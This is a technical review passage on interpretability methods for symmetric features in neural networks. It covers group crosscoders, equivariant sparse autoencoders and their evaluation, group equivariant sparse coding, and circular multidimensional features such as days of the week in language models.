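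The group's 32 elements are 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and the same 16 rotations combined with a flip. Gorton calls the group D32, but it would be D16 under the convention that calls a group of eight elements D4.

Gorton prepared the training data from ImageNet photographs as follows:

1. Run InceptionV1 on the original photograph and its transformed versions, and record the grid of activations in mixed3b for each.
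2. Choose ten positions in the original's grid, favouring those with large activations. All ten must lie inside a circle, to avoid the edge effects that rotation causes.
3. Undo the rotation or flip on each transformed grid and read off the activations at the same ten positions.

Each position now has 32 activations, all for the same part of the photograph. Step 3 moves the positions back but does not change the channels, so the activations still differ in which channels respond.

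Let ψ(x) be the activation at one such position in the original image. The encoder receives only this activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc ψ(x) + b_enc)

The decoder has to predict all 32. It has a separate direction D_i(g) for each feature i and each group element g, and a separate offset b(g):

ψ̂(gx) = Σ f_i D_i(g) + b(g)

The 32 directions for one feature, placed end to end, form one long dictionary vector D_i, and each direction is a block of it. Training minimises the average of

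Σ_g ‖ψ(gx) − ψ̂(gx)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖D_i‖

The first term is the prediction error over all 32 versions. The second encourages sparsity, with λ = 3 × 10⁻⁷. It multiplies each strength by the length of its dictionary vector because the crosscoder could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every vector.

The fixed strengths match the extended hypothesis, but the hypothesis also requires D_i(g) = ρ(g)D_i(e), with the same matrix ρ(g) for every feature. The crosscoder learns every block without this constraint, so it could describe a network in which no such matrix exists. Gorton did not test whether one matrix relates the learned blocks. The crosscoder can predict only those parts of a rotated activation that the original activation determines.

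### Finding the same feature at another angle

Photographs contain curves at every angle, so the crosscoder still learns separate features for different orientations. Their blocks show how these features are related. For example, suppose there are four rotations, and a layer has four curve neurons, numbered by orientation, and two line neurons, one horizontal and one vertical. The table lists which neuron is active in each block.

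| Feature | Original | After 90° | After 180° | After 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Curve B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Horizontal line | horizontal | vertical | horizontal | vertical |

The dictionary vectors for curves A and B have a cosine of 0 because no column has the same neuron active for both. Moving each block of A one place to the left, with the first going to the end, gives B exactly. Gorton therefore tries every rearrangement that corresponds to a group element and keeps the highest cosine:

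S_ij = max over g of cos(D_i, gD_j)

Here gD_j is the dictionary vector of feature j with its blocks rearranged. The numbers inside each block stay in order. For curves A and B, the score is 1.

With flips included, a rotation shifts the 16 unflipped blocks and the 16 flipped blocks separately. A flip should exchange the two halves and reverse the order of the blocks after the first in each half. Two flips should restore the original order, but applying the rule in Gorton's paper twice doesn't, because it reverses only one half. If the code follows the written rule, some pairs of mirror-image features would have scores that are too low. Curves and lines would be largely unaffected, because their mirror images are also rotations of them.

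### Feature families and their symmetries

Gorton plotted the features with UMAP, a method for placing similar items close together in two dimensions. The group crosscoder's features formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families researchers had identified by hand. Some clusters had further structure. In a cluster of divots and corners, for example, the features ranged from angular to curved. A similar plot for a standard SAE showed structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less obvious.

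The comparison gives the crosscoder an advantage, because Gorton measured the crosscoder's features with the maximum over the group and the SAE's features with the ordinary cosine. Curves A and B in the example above are unrelated under the ordinary cosine but identical under the maximum. The clearer families could therefore come largely from the similarity score rather than from better features.

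A fairer comparison could use the responses of an ordinary SAE. Before using crosscoders, Gorton recorded how strongly each SAE latent responded to every transformed version of many images, and rearranged those responses in much the same way. These lists of responses become so long that they are hard to analyse, and Gorton reports no results from them.

The blocks can also show the symmetry of a single feature. In the table, the horizontal line has the same neuron active in the first and third blocks, so it repeats after 180°. Curve A has a different neuron active in every block, so it repeats only after 360°. Gorton calculated the cosines between all pairs of blocks for three real features of decreasing curvature. The curve's blocks matched again only after a full turn, while the line's matched after a half-turn. This is expected, because a half-turn makes a curve bend the opposite way but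 leaves a line looking the same.

These results are good evidence that the method can recover symmetries that researchers already expected in a well-studied layer. They don't show how well it would work elsewhere, because Gorton tested only one layer of one network. Gorton presented the results mainly as plots and gave no dictionary size, reconstruction error or numerical score for the clusters. Gorton also didn't change any features to see whether the network's output would change as expected.

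### A dictionary that grows with the group

Each feature needs one block for every group element. The layer mixed3b has 480 channels, so a dictionary vector has 480 numbers in an ordinary SAE and 32 × 480 = 15,360 in the group crosscoder. Halving the angle between rotations would double this, and a group with rotations by every angle would need infinitely many blocks. The encoder doesn't grow, because its only input is the original activation, so generating an image that strongly activates a feature takes no more compute than with an ordinary SAE.

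Curves at different orientations still have separate features, so the longer vectors don't reduce the number of features. If the extended hypothesis held exactly, 31 of each feature's 32 blocks would also be redundant, because one matrix for the 22.5° rotation and another for the flip could produce them from the first block.

Gorton suggested extending the method to other groups, such as changes of scale or hue, and to other kinds of data, but there seems to have been little follow-up. Michaud and colleagues cite group crosscoders but use ordinary SAEs in their experiments. Erdogan and Lucic use group crosscoders as a baseline for a method whose dictionary does not grow with the size of the group.

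## Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Erdogan and Lucic (2025) introduced equivariant SAEs in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*. An equivariant SAE learns each direction only once, for the canonical input, and uses a matrix to produce the rotated versions, unlike a group crosscoder.

### How symmetry confuses an ordinary SAE

Suppose a network stores "snout" along four orthogonal unit vectors, D_0 to D_3, one for each orientation, and the orientations are equally common. A wide SAE can learn all four as unconnected latents and reconstruct every activation.

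A narrower SAE might have only one latent for the snout. Let its direction be u = c_0 D_0 + c_1 D_1 + c_2 D_2 + c_3 D_3, with length 1 and no negative coefficients. The best reconstruction of each D_i along u has strength c_i and squared error 1 − c_i². Since the squared coefficients add up to 1, the squared error averaged over the four orientations is always 3/4. Learning D_0 alone therefore gives the same average error as learning the blend (D_0 + D_1 + D_2 + D_3)/2, which has a cosine of only 0.5 with each true direction.

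The number of dictionaries with the same loss grows exponentially with the number of such features. If there are ten, their 40 directions are orthogonal, and the SAE has one latent per feature, each latent can represent any of its feature's four orientations. This gives 4¹⁰ (more than a million) dictionaries with the same loss, not counting those in which a latent blends several orientations.

Some ties remain when the directions overlap. If all rotated versions of an image are equally common and ρ(r) preserves lengths, we can replace each dictionary direction D_i by ρ(r)D_i and adjust the encoder to match. The new SAE makes the same error on ψ(rx) as the old one made on ψ(x), so the total loss doesn't change. Different explanations therefore fit the activations equally well, and the loss doesn't favour the more faithful one. Erdogan and Lucic call this problem unidentifiability.

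The error is much smaller in a nearly invariant network. In the earlier example, where neighbouring directions had a cosine of 0.9 and opposite ones 0.8, the normalised blend leaves an average error of 0.1, compared with about 0.19 for D_0 alone. Training then clearly favours the blend, and the SAE loses only the small part of the activation that encodes orientation.

SAEs also disagree between runs without any obvious symmetry. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random seed. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with suitable design choices, TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs. Removing the ties that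 symmetry creates would therefore not make SAEs fully reproducible.

### One code for every orientation

An equivariant SAE tries to give all versions of an image the same code. Its encoder receives the activation of any version, gx₀, and its decoder reconstructs the activation of the canonical version, x₀. The encoder has two layers with a ReLU between them:

z = TopK(W_2 ReLU(W_1 ψ(gx₀) + b_1) + b_2)

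The decoder is the usual weighted sum, W_dec z + b.

A single layer would often be too weak. Take a plane in activation space that a quarter-turn rotates by 90°, with coordinates (a, b). A one-layer encoder can only compute scores of the form w_1 a + w_2 b, plus a constant. A half-turn reverses the sign of the weighted sum, so the score can stay the same for every image only if both weights are zero. The encoder would have to ignore the plane completely. With a ReLU between two layers, it can compute

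ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b) = |a| + |b|

which stays the same when (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

The two layers make an invariant code possible, but they don't guarantee one. Erdogan and Lucic therefore tried three training objectives:

- The canonical loss gives the SAE the activation of a transformed image and compares its output with the activation of the canonical image. It updates the encoder and the decoder together.
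- The latent loss adds a penalty on the difference between the codes for two versions of an image. The decoder plays no part in this penalty, so the penalty can change only the encoder.
- The output loss adds a penalty on the difference between the two reconstructions instead. This penalty can change both the encoder and the decoder.

The last two also need a reconstruction term, because an encoder could satisfy either penalty by giving every image the same code. Erdogan and Lucic set the penalty weight to 1 in all their experiments.

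The output loss is the more permissive of the two, since different codes can have the same reconstruction. In the earlier dictionary of three colours, for example, the strengths (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both produce the zero vector. The choice made little difference on images of shapes, where the three objectives' probe scores differed by at most 0.05.

### Turning the reconstruction back

The decoder returns the canonical activation, but the goal is usually to explain the activation of the image as it appears. For C4, the SAE multiplies its output by a power of M, the fitted matrix for a quarter-turn:

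ψ̂(r^p x₀) = M^p (W_dec z + b)

For D4 it uses products of M and the flip matrix, R. Erdogan and Lucic fit both matrices separately from the SAE.

The same matrices can transform the dictionary. If MD_i is almost equal to D_i, the feature is nearly invariant to a quarter-turn. If the two differ, applying powers of M to D_i gives the version of the feature for each orientation.

The formula requires p, the number of quarter-turns, which the SAE can't supply because its encoder is designed to give all four rotated versions of an image the same code. In an experiment, the researcher knows p from having rotated the image. For other images, p has to be estimated, perhaps by computing all four candidates and choosing the one closest to the real activation. In a nearly invariant network, the four candidates lie close together, so their errors are similar and this method could easily choose the wrong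 orientation.

Someone also has to choose the canonical versions. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) avoids this choice by averaging a network's features over several views of the same object and training the encoder to predict the average from each view. Under C4, however, the average of ψ(x), ψ(rx), ψ(r²x) and ψ(r³x) keeps only the components on the fixed lines of the activation space. The components on the sign-changing lines and in the planes cancel out, so the four different activations could not be recovered from the average.

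### Changes between the two versions

The equivariant SAE first appeared in November 2025, and the evidence for it changed considerably in the later revision, *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*.

| | November 2025 | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations | quarter-turns | quarter-turns, with and without flips |
| Data | images of shapes | toy model, shapes, galaxies, blood cells |
| Networks | two small autoencoders | these and three larger pretrained networks |
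| Encoder of the equivariant SAE | two layers | two layers |
| Encoder of the ordinary SAE | one layer | two layers |

The last row matters most for interpreting the results. In the first version, the equivariant SAE's encoder had a hidden layer of 512 units that its competitor's lacked, so part of its advantage could have come from the extra layer. The revision rules out that explanation by giving every SAE a two-layer encoder.

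The revision also changes the emphasis. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* presents the method as adaptive, because M adjusts to how equivariant the network is. For example, M can be the identity if the network is invariant. The revision starts from the extended linear representation hypothesis and the problem of unidentifiability, and adds a warning against judging SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations.

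It also adds stronger baselines. One is a wider ordinary SAE, with more room for separate copies of each feature. Another is the archetypal SAE, which builds its dictionary directions from averages of real activations to make them more stable. The toy experiments also include a group crosscoder.

### A toy model with known features

Erdogan and Lucic's toy model used artificial 16-dimensional activations built from 8, 16, 18 or 32 known features. Each feature had four transformed versions in the main experiment and 8, 16 or 32 in further experiments. Every SAE could use three latents at a time.

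The SAE evaluation used three metrics. The first is the mean squared reconstruction error. The second, feature recovery, matches each true direction to a different dictionary direction so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The third, feature detection, measures how well a logistic probe can detect each feature from the few latents whose average activation changes most when that feature is present.

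The F1 score measures detection by combining the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe that never finds a case, even if cases are so rare that the probe's predictions are nearly always correct.

Equivariant SAEs recovered and detected features better than the baselines, especially when the probe could use only one latent, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. They had far fewer parameters than the wide SAEs and the group crosscoder.

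The runs with randomly chosen canonical inputs, whose feature recovery came up earlier, also show how loosely the measures are connected. These are the average scores for the output loss:

| True features | Reconstruction error | Feature recovery | Detection with one latent | Detection with four latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.095 | 0.733 | 0.682 | 0.848 |
| 16 | 0.095 | 0.825 | 0.553 | 0.794 |
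| 18 | 0.094 | 0.790 | 0.498 | 0.723 |
| 32 | 0.094 | 0.790 | 0.285 | 0.506 |

As the number of features rises from 8 to 32, the reconstruction error barely changes while detection with one latent falls by more than half. The error alone therefore doesn't show that single latents have become much less informative. But each row is a different problem, so the table doesn't show that reconstruction error is a bad way to rank competing SAEs.

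### Testing 180 questions about shapes

Erdogan and Lucic trained probes to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the images of shapes, which have one of eight shapes in each quadrant:

- 8 ask whether a shape appears at all (S).
- 28 ask whether it appears in a given orientation (SO).
- 32 ask whether it appears in a given quadrant (SP).
- 112 specify both the orientation and the quadrant (SPO).

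About 97% of the answers to the SPO questions are "no", which is why accuracy would be a poor score.

The probes take as input activations reconstructed from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 selected latents. Each probe is an XGBoost model, which combines 100 small decision trees and can find non-linear patterns. The scores therefore measure how much information the selected latents carry, but not whether a linear probe could extract it.

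The table below gives F1 scores for C4 with k = 8, averaged over three networks and three seeds. The equivariant SAE is the one trained with the canonical loss.

| Question | Ordinary SAE, 4 latents | Equivariant SAE, 4 latents | Ordinary SAE, 16 latents | Equivariant SAE, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.664 | 0.734 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| SO | 0.551 | 0.767 | 0.806 | 0.891 |
| SP | 0.289 | 0.430 | 0.629 | 0.665 |
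| SPO | 0.351 | 0.507 | 0.689 | 0.736 |

With a single latent, the gap for orientation is even larger, at 0.450 against 0.081. An equivariant SAE has the best score in 79 of 80 comparisons across both groups, both values of k (4 and 8), all five limits and all four kinds of question. The exception is the question about quadrants under D4 with k = 8 and 16 latents, where the wide ordinary SAE scores 0.639 and the best equivariant one scores 0.599.

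The limit on latents favours the equivariant SAE, because one of its latents can cover four orientations. We can correct for this by allowing the ordinary SAE four times as many. In the table, the ordinary SAE's scores with 16 latents are all higher than the equivariant SAE's scores with four. With k = 4, however, the equivariant SAE still scores higher after this correction. For orientation, for example, it scores 0.760 with four latents, while the ordinary SAE scores 0.647 with 16. So the method does more than save dictionary entries, but only in some settings.

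A more serious difficulty is that an invariant code doesn't encode how far the image has turned. In the first version, probes on the latents got worse on questions about orientation and position. The SAE restores this information by multiplying its reconstruction by M^p, but the experimenter supplies p, which an ordinary SAE is not given.

The scores fit this explanation. For the equivariant SAE with four latents, finding a shape in a particular orientation is no harder than finding it in any orientation (0.767 against 0.734), but for the ordinary SAE it is clearly harder (0.551 against 0.664). If every shape turns with the image, then p gives most of the answer to an SO question once the probe has detected the shape.

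The S questions give a fairer comparison because their answers don't depend on how the image is rotated. The equivariant SAE has a modest lead on them, 0.070 with four latents and 0.045 with 16. Giving p to the ordinary SAE's probe as an extra input would show how much of the equivariant SAE's larger leads elsewhere comes from better features.

### Galaxies and blood cells

The tests on scientific images avoid this problem. GalaxyMNIST has 10,000 images of galaxies in four classes, and MLL23 has 41,906 images of blood cells of 18 types. Rotating or flipping an image does not change the galaxy's class or the cell's type, so p does not help predict these labels.

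The networks are also more realistic. The galaxy model is a convolutional network that other researchers trained on a million galaxy images and then refined on another 170,000. The blood-cell model is a vision transformer trained on more than 380,000 images of single cells from 13 datasets. The galaxy SAEs, like the fitted matrix, treat each position separately. For the cells, Erdogan and Lucic used the transformer's single summary vector for the whole image. They tried k = 8, 16 and 32, and replaced the decision trees with logistic regression, so these probes do test what is linearly readable.

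On this data too, equivariant SAEs learned more useful features for classification than ordinary SAEs did, despite worse reconstructions. This is the best evidence that the method can help with networks people actually use, though invariant labels suit a method that learns an invariant code. An obvious alternative would be to average an ordinary SAE's latents over all rotations of an image, which also gives an invariant code and requires neither M nor a canonical input.

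The comparison also depends on the ordinary SAEs' training data. Training only on canonical images gives them no examples of rotated ones, while training on every rotation makes them divide the same number of latents among many more patterns. Either could lower their scores, but more training data would help with the first problem and a wider dictionary with the second.

### What a worse reconstruction means

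Erdogan and Lucic conclude that, under symmetries, reconstruction quality can be inversely related to the usefulness of features, and they caution against using reconstruction quality as a key measure. Their results show that an SAE with a higher reconstruction error can have more useful latents, but the reasons for the higher error are less clear.

Part of the reconstruction error must come from M. Even if the SAE reconstructed the canonical activation perfectly, multiplying by M^p would still leave the part of the activation that M fails to predict. In the fits reported earlier, that is about 6% of the activation variance for the galaxy model and 12% for the blood-cell model. An ordinary SAE doesn't have this error because it reconstructs the rotated activation directly. Reporting the error on canonical activations separately from the error that M adds would show whether the learned directions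 also fit worse.

Building in symmetry doesn't always make reconstruction worse. *Fast Rotational Sparse Coding* (2018) represented small image patches as weighted sums of learned patterns that could each rotate. On two test images, its error with one pattern per patch was lower than a standard method's with two. Researchers know how to rotate a pattern on a grid of pixels, but they have to estimate the corresponding map between activations, and an exact one may not exist.

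Other work supports the warning about reconstruction without depending on M. In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, SAEs trained with limited compute seemed to have converged according to their reconstruction loss, but the similarity between their dictionaries was within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested whether SAE directions can change a model's output as intended. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from images and survey data, including a map of where the survey detected an object. Moving that map by 25 pixels reduced the estimated brightness in one colour band by 79%, though the image had not changed. Kendiukhov tried to reverse this by adding a direction to the model's activations. Directions from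 15 SAE dictionaries of different sizes, sparsity levels and seeds recovered between 26% and 75% of the lost brightness, and changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18 percentage points. A dictionary's reconstruction accuracy did not predict how much brightness it recovered. Thirteen of the 15 did worse than a direction found by subtracting one average activation from another.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) had already noted in *SAEBench* that the practical relevance of such unsupervised measures was unclear. Their benchmarks add tests of interpretability, disentanglement and practical use. But replacing reconstruction with these tests isn't straightforward either.

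### Are probes a better yardstick?

Chanin audited SAEBench in three ways. The first repeated each evaluation of the same SAE with different random seeds. The second tracked scores during training, when a good measure should generally improve. The third used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features to compare each benchmark with how well an SAE had recovered those features.

Two benchmarks failed badly. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting certain latents removes a bias from a probe. Even at its standard setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting latents damages one probe without damaging related ones. At its standard setting, its scores barely correlated with the recovery of true features. With 500 latents deleted, both scores got worse as training continued.

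Probes on a few latents did much better. In the artificial data, their accuracy on single features correlated with true feature recovery at 0.70 when they used one latent and 0.76 when they used four. The most reliable version covered 113 datasets instead of five, and its score varied by about 0.2% between repeated evaluations. This supports Erdogan and Lucic's choice of probes over most of the alternatives.

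Probe scores are less helpful near their maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE in Chanin's artificial test detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, while their scores for recovering the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The shape scores are mostly far below the maximum. Probe scores were also poor at distinguishing SAEs that differed in only one setting. In Chanin's comparisons, the benchmarks' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs but only 0.08 for similar ones. An ordinary SAE and an equivariant one are very different, so the large gaps on shapes are unlikely to be noise, but the small differences among the three equivariant objectives could be.

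Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly and consistently than any benchmark did. It is therefore precise, but it may not measure feature quality. Chanin makes the same point about any repeatable, sensitive score, which is why the audit includes data with known features. For equivariant SAEs, reconstruction error may still be useful for comparing two SAEs with the same design, but misleading for comparing an equivariant SAE with an ordinary one.

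A good probe score also doesn't show that the SAE contributed anything. Chanin cites work in which random features matched trained SAEs on probing tasks, and other work in which plain logistic regression on the raw activations beat sparse probes on SAE latents. Logistic regression did better even with little data or noisy labels, where SAEs might have been expected to help. For classifying galaxies alone, the raw activations may well be the better input. The case for SAE latents is that a person can examine a few of them individually, which classification scores don't measure.

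*VFUSE* reports exceptions in certain blocks of two protein models, where linear probes detected hazardous designs significantly better from SAE latents than from the models' own activations. In general, though, an equivariant SAE should outperform the raw activations, an ordinary SAE, and a random dictionary combined with the same M before its probe scores count as evidence of good features. The comparison with the random dictionary would separate the value of the learned directions from the value of knowing the rotation.

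Researchers can also test interpretability with automated explanations, where one language model describes a latent and another scores the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that the scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the procedure, so comparing scores between papers is unreliable.

### Sparse coding with a built-in group

Sparse coding, an older method related to the SAE, represents an image as a sparse sum of learned patterns. Like SAEs, it can store rotated copies of a pattern without encoding how they are related. Several researchers added transformations to sparse coding before anyone applied the idea to network activations.

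Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen, in *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding* (2023), generate a whole family of patterns from one canonical pattern. If φ(g) is the pattern after transformation g, the image I is

I = Σ_g a(g) φ(g) + noise

For C4, a quarter-turn of the image cyclically shifts the four strengths by one place, as in the regular representation. In general, a transformation h replaces each strength a(g) with a(h⁻¹g).

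This looks like the opposite of the extended linear representation hypothesis, in which strengths stay fixed and directions move. In fact, the two descriptions give the same sum:

Σ_g a(h⁻¹g) φ(g) = Σ_g a(g) φ(hg)

On the left, the strengths move while the dictionary stays the same, and on the right, each pattern moves while the strengths stay the same. The sparse code of Shewmake and colleagues contains the orientation, so the image can be rebuilt without supplying it separately. However, their code needs one strength for each combination of pattern and group element, while an equivariant SAE needs only one per feature.

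Unlike an SAE, which computes its code in a single pass, this model computes the strengths iteratively. Units with similar patterns suppress one another until their strengths stop changing. The amount of suppression depends on the dot product of the two patterns, so the model would normally have to store a dot product for every pair. Because all the patterns are generated from a single pattern, the dot product of φ(g) and φ(h) depends only on g⁻¹h, and a group with 1,000 elements requires 1,000 numbers instead of a million.

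Shewmake and colleagues prove that the resulting code is exactly equivariant, while an equivariant SAE learns to be only approximately invariant. They assume a known transformation that preserves distances, such as a rotation or shift of the image. The matrix M between activations may stretch some directions, so the proof doesn't directly apply to M.

Their model also handles objects that move separately, whereas an equivariant SAE has one p for the whole image. If an image is the sum of a dog and a cat, its strengths are the sum of those for each animal, and turning the dog changes only the dog's share. This assumes that neither animal hides the other. The only experiment used artificial scenes, with shifts instead of rotations. The strengths moved with the objects as the proof predicts, but the researchers constructed the patterns themselves, so it remains open whether the model could learn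 good patterns from photographs. *Visual Scene Representation with Hierarchical Equivariant Sparse Coding*, by Shewmake, Buracas and colleagues, develops the same approach for objects made of parts.

Earlier models also tried to learn the transformations. *Transformational Sparse Coding* (2017) describes a model that arranges common transformations in a tree, because allowing each image its own transformation made the code too hard to compute. The model performed comparably to ordinary sparse coding on natural images. *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding* (2023) presents a model that learns shapes and continuous transformations separately and without labels. Applying this approach to network activations would be attractive because the transformation would not have to be known in advance.

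### Larger groups

Erdogan and Lucic tested groups of four and eight elements on real networks. A much larger group may need no more matrices. The reorderings of ten identical atoms, for example, form a group of more than 3.6 million elements, but one swap and one cyclic shift generate them all, so two matrices would again be enough. The bigger obstacles are that training could use only a tiny sample of the transformed versions and that errors in the two matrices would build up over long products.

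Rotations by arbitrary angles need a different construction, since there is no smallest turn to repeat. For rotations of a flat image, we could learn a matrix A and use the matrix exponential exp(tA) for a turn by angle t. Rotations in three dimensions need three such matrices, which must satisfy further equations to combine correctly. The encoder would also have to give the same code to infinitely many rotated versions of each input.

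Molecules and proteins have these symmetries and are among the most natural applications of equivariant SAEs. For now, work on molecular and protein models seems to rely on ordinary SAEs. *VFUSE*, for example, trained them on RoseTTAFold3 and RFDiffusion3, which predict and design the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A researcher using an equivariant SAE on such a model would also need to know how the model's activations respond to a rotation. If the model's designers built that response into the architecture, ρ(g) is known and needs no fitting. Otherwise, the researcher must first establish that a matrix can describe the response.

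## Features that need more than one dimension

An equivariant SAE still pairs each latent with a single direction, but under the extended hypothesis, a feature that records all four orientations needs a plane or a family of directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about language models without starting from symmetry. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they looked for features that occupy two or more dimensions in models trained on ordinary text.

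### When a feature splits into smaller ones

We could put any two features side by side and call the pair a two-dimensional feature, so the idea needs a test that excludes such pairs. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function f that assigns a point in a low-dimensional space to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift that space so that its coordinates divide into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

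- They are separable, meaning statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- They form a mixture, meaning that the points come from two non-overlapping sets, one of which has fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own axis and no two were active together.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Real data rarely meets these conditions exactly, so there are also two graded measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

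Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at the corners of a regular heptagon, with each day equally common. However we rotate the heptagon, one coordinate gives at least 1.95 bits of information about the other, and no narrow band contains more than two of the points. The heptagon therefore scores as fairly irreducible.

Four orientations of a dog, represented at the corners of a square, form a separable feature, even though C4 acts on the plane by an irreducible representation. If the corners are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), turning the axes by 45° makes the coordinates two independent signs, with zero mutual information. Engels and colleagues use "irreducible" to describe how the data is distributed, whereas in group theory it describes the matrices ρ(g). Two independent yes-or-no features could describe the four orientations, but a quarter-turn would swap them and reverse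 one sign.

Engels and colleagues also considered a definition closer to the one in group theory, under which a subspace is reducible if the model gives the same answers when it processes two parts of the subspace separately and adds the results. They preferred the statistical definition because this one requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an unsupervised search.

### Why the hypothesis stays additive

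The revised hypothesis replaces each direction D_i with a matrix V_i that has one column for each dimension of the feature:

ψ(x) = Σ V_i f_i(x)

For a one-dimensional feature, V_i is just D_i and f_i(x) is the strength z_i(x). For a weekday feature in a plane spanned by perpendicular unit vectors v_1 and v_2, the contribution to the activation is

r cos θ v_1 + r sin θ v_2

In Olah's example of weekdays on a circle, the angle θ determines the day and the radius r determines its strength. The feature's contribution still adds to those of other features and scales with r, so we drop only the assumption that the feature has a fixed direction. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense.

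Superposition is also possible with multidimensional features, because their subspaces only need to be nearly orthogonal, and the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the activation space. Engels and colleagues prove a lower bound on this number, but its exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension, which is a reason to expect networks to use low-dimensional features.

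### Finding circles with an ordinary SAE

Each SAE latent has only one direction, but an SAE can approximate a circle with many latents. If only one latent may be active at a time, 8 evenly spaced directions reconstruct a circle of radius 1 with an average squared error of 0.05, and 24 directions reduce the error to 0.006. Two perpendicular directions could reconstruct the circle exactly, with an offset because latents can't be negative. But both latents would have to be active for nearly every point, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger set.

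Neighbouring directions in such a set have a high cosine similarity, which makes the set possible to find:

1. Cluster the SAE's dictionary directions by cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct the activations using only the latents in one cluster.
3. Look at the main directions of variation in the result, by eye or with the two measures above.

Engels and colleagues applied this to about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, grouped into 1,000 clusters. They inspected about half of the clusters and found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century arranged in circles. The circles appeared mainly in the second and third principal components, because the first component tracked intensity. Since intensity changes the circle's radius, the whole shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

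The measures ranked the three clusters 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, which suggests that they can pick out such features automatically. But the ranking depends on how the two measures are combined, and another way of combining them put the months 105th.

In Mistral 7B, the search produced roughly 2,700 clusters. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 and found only two clear examples of multi-dimensional features, again days and months. The word "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The researchers don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses most of them.

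### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether a circle in the activations affects the model's answers, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every distance up to a full cycle.

| Model | Correct on weekdays | Correct on months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
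| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has the circular representations. The two larger models can, and the interventions were on those models.

For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the top five principal components of the activations at the starting day's word to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They then wrote the point for a different day into the plane the probe found, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. If the plane is enough to determine the answer, the model should answer as if the prompt had named the new day. They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

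In the early layers, changing the plane had almost the same effect as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word with the one from a prompt naming the new day. Changing the plane usually worked better than replacing all five main directions and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the plane found by clustering SAE latents worked nearly as well as a plane fitted directly to the prompts. The fitted plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits on average, or odds of about 13 to 1, and the SAE plane put it ahead by 2.01, or about 7 to 1. When the researchers used the same two planes at layer 6, the fitted plane had almost no effect, but the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32 logits.

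These interventions are good evidence that two dimensions encode the day of the week in a form that the models use, but weaker evidence for the circular order. With only seven average activations in five dimensions, a probe might also fit a circle with the days shuffled. Comparing the two fits would show how much the order contributes. The SAE clusters separately support the order, as do the activations themselves, where the circle was visible in the top two components at many layers without any fitting to the labels. The interventions don't explain how the models add the number of days.

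### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study how SAEs encode such shapes in general. They model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different representation manifold, a curve or surface that contains the values of one concept. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, the angle, but spans a two-dimensional plane.

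An SAE could encode a manifold in three ways. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the whole shape, and their strengths vary as we move along it. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, so one latent switches off as the next switches on. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap in each region, and no small set of them spans the whole shape.

To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built 128-dimensional activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, with four present at a time. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when very few latents were active and diluted them when many were. Capture was best with around four active latents, an average of only one per manifold, which is too few to capture most of these shapes completely.

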